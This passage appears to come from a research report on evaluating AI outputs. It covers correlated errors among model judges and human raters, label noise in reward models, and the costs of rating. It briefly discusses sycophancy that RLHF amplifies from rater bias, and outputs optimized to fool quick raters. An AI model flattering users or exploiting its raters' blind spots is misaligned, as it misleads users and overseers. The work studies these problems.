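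Most recent measurements concern language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% Kohli calculated for independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

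Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, but 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate. The majority vote of those three was still more accurate (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of eleven (91.5%), even though the larger panel was equivalent to more independent judges. Accuracy can therefore matter more than independence, and Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of independent judges doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

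In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

People may share fewer errors than models do, so these correlations can't simply be applied to human raters. But human errors aren't independent either. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, argue that the usual methods for combining crowd labels don't account enough for correlations between workers. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) notes that differences in difficulty make workers' errors correlate, but expects the effect to be small. Shared bias can be a bigger problem. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites research in which people predicting sports results were biased in the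 same direction, so pooling their predictions didn't necessarily help.

Raters of chatbot answers have at least one such bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters lean this way, the reward model will favour agreement too, and that optimization can amplify such a bias but doesn't create it. An error that misleads nearly every rater gets more approval than one that misleads only a few, so correlations measured on ordinary outputs may understate the problem after training.

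### Long checks of a sample

A company could check every output for 4 minutes or, using the same total time, check a quarter of them for 16 minutes each. If it only wants to catch as many errors as possible, brief checks of everything work better under the simple curve, because the first minutes on each output catch more errors than later ones. Among 1,000 outputs with one B error each, 4-minute checks of all of them find 163 errors, and 16-minute checks of 250 find 124.

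Long checks can find more errors than brief ones if raters need time to read before they can search. If reading takes 3 minutes, brief checks leave one minute for searching and find 44 errors, while long checks find 108. Brief checks still find more A errors, 354 compared with 225. Long checks of a sample therefore make most sense for long documents with errors that are hard to find. They can also show what quick raters miss, since a small random sample can reveal a common type of error that seldom appears in the quick labels.

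For C errors, the company would do better to spend the money on expertise. If the drug error is type A for a pharmacist, the pharmacist would find 78% of such errors in 4 minutes, while a lay rater would find 10% in 16 minutes. Even at four times the lay rater's hourly rate, the pharmacist would cost the same per review and find far more errors.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested a similar trade-off. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a good label and 10 cents for a weak one. A small language model produced the weak labels. They trained a larger model on yes-or-no tasks, using the weak labels first and then the good ones.

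| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, weak labels made up 90% of the total but only about half the cost. A company with a small budget should therefore buy many cheap labels, and one with a large budget good ones. In a separate test on exam questions, larger models also needed fewer good labels, probably because they had already learned most of the information in them. But the inputs weren't chosen to fool the weak labeller. If the outputs were optimized against quick raters, the cheap labels would tend to be wrong in the same direction, and good labels would probably be worth buying at a lower budget.

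### What cleaner labels are worth to a reward model

Longer checks are useful for training only if the reward model benefits from the cleaner labels. A rough calculation gives the benefit when errors are random. Suppose 60% of well-informed raters prefer one answer to another, a lead of 20 percentage points. If a share ε of labels flips at random, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so it falls to 8 points with 30% of labels flipped and to 16 points with 10% flipped.

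The number of labels needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the lead quadruples the number. Cutting random errors from 30% to 10% doubles the measured lead, which has about the same effect as collecting four times as many labels. A longer check that achieved this would save rating time overall if it took less than four times as long. This doesn't apply to errors that consistently favor one side.

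Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, used simulations to measure the effect of random errors. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and generated 40,000 comparisons with error rates from 5% to 38%, making errors more likely when two answers had similar scores. They trained new reward models on these comparisons and used each one to pick the best of 500 answers to every test prompt.

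Performance fell as label errors increased, but the size of the drop depended on the training method. Standard Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, a simpler classifier, which learns whether each answer won or lost without comparing it with the other answer, did better. Cleaner labels should therefore be worth more to a developer who uses the standard method, and a developer who can't afford them could change the method instead.

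Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that making half the training labels arbitrary lowered a reward model's average score from 84.3% to 75.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better answer higher. Label errors can do much more damage in other settings. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which covers systems that learn to control movement from preferences, reports that some methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as label errors rose to 20%.

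In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. One possible reason is that many labels were already wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If so, random swaps would correct some labels and make others wrong, and swapping 10% would raise the error rate only from 39% to 41%.

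The 39% estimate may be too high. If that many labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of them. Wu's smaller model stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the training labels swapped. If Wu tested it on the dataset's own labels, as seems likely, either fewer than 39% of the labels are wrong or the model had learned some of the raters' mistakes.

Which labels are wrong may matter more than how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the reward signal was nearly destroyed, while swapping the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Subtle errors probably produce many close pairs, since a flawed answer that looks sound will score about as well as a sound one. Longer checks might therefore be most valuable on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, which is more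 like a persuasive error that misleads every rater. Raters who simply can't tell two answers apart will guess right about half the time.

Label errors can also be hard to notice during training. Wu used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were swapped, the undamaged model scored the chosen answers no higher than random ones. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress.

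A small set of clean labels can help correct a larger, noisy set. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reserved 5% of the labels in each of three datasets as a clean set and added simulated errors to the rest. Its method estimates how likely a rater is to mislabel each output and adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar outputs. It then trains the reward model with a formula that offsets the estimated errors.

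The table uses R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best method without clean labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Better reward models also led to safer chatbots. One language model scored 0.665 on HarmBench, a safety test, after training with the uncorrected reward model, 0.727 with the best method that used no clean labels, and 0.794 with CleanRM.

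The clean labels improved R² only modestly, since the best method without them achieved at least three-quarters of the gain on every dataset. On UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues saw little further benefit after using about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. The extra clean labels made almost no difference when 5% of the other labels were wrong, but a clear difference when 15% were.

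A company could produce such a set by giving raters much longer on a few outputs, but the labels have to be clean. If the same raters labeled this set, they would catch many B errors with the extra time. Most C errors would still have the wrong label in both sets, so the method would treat those labels as correct.
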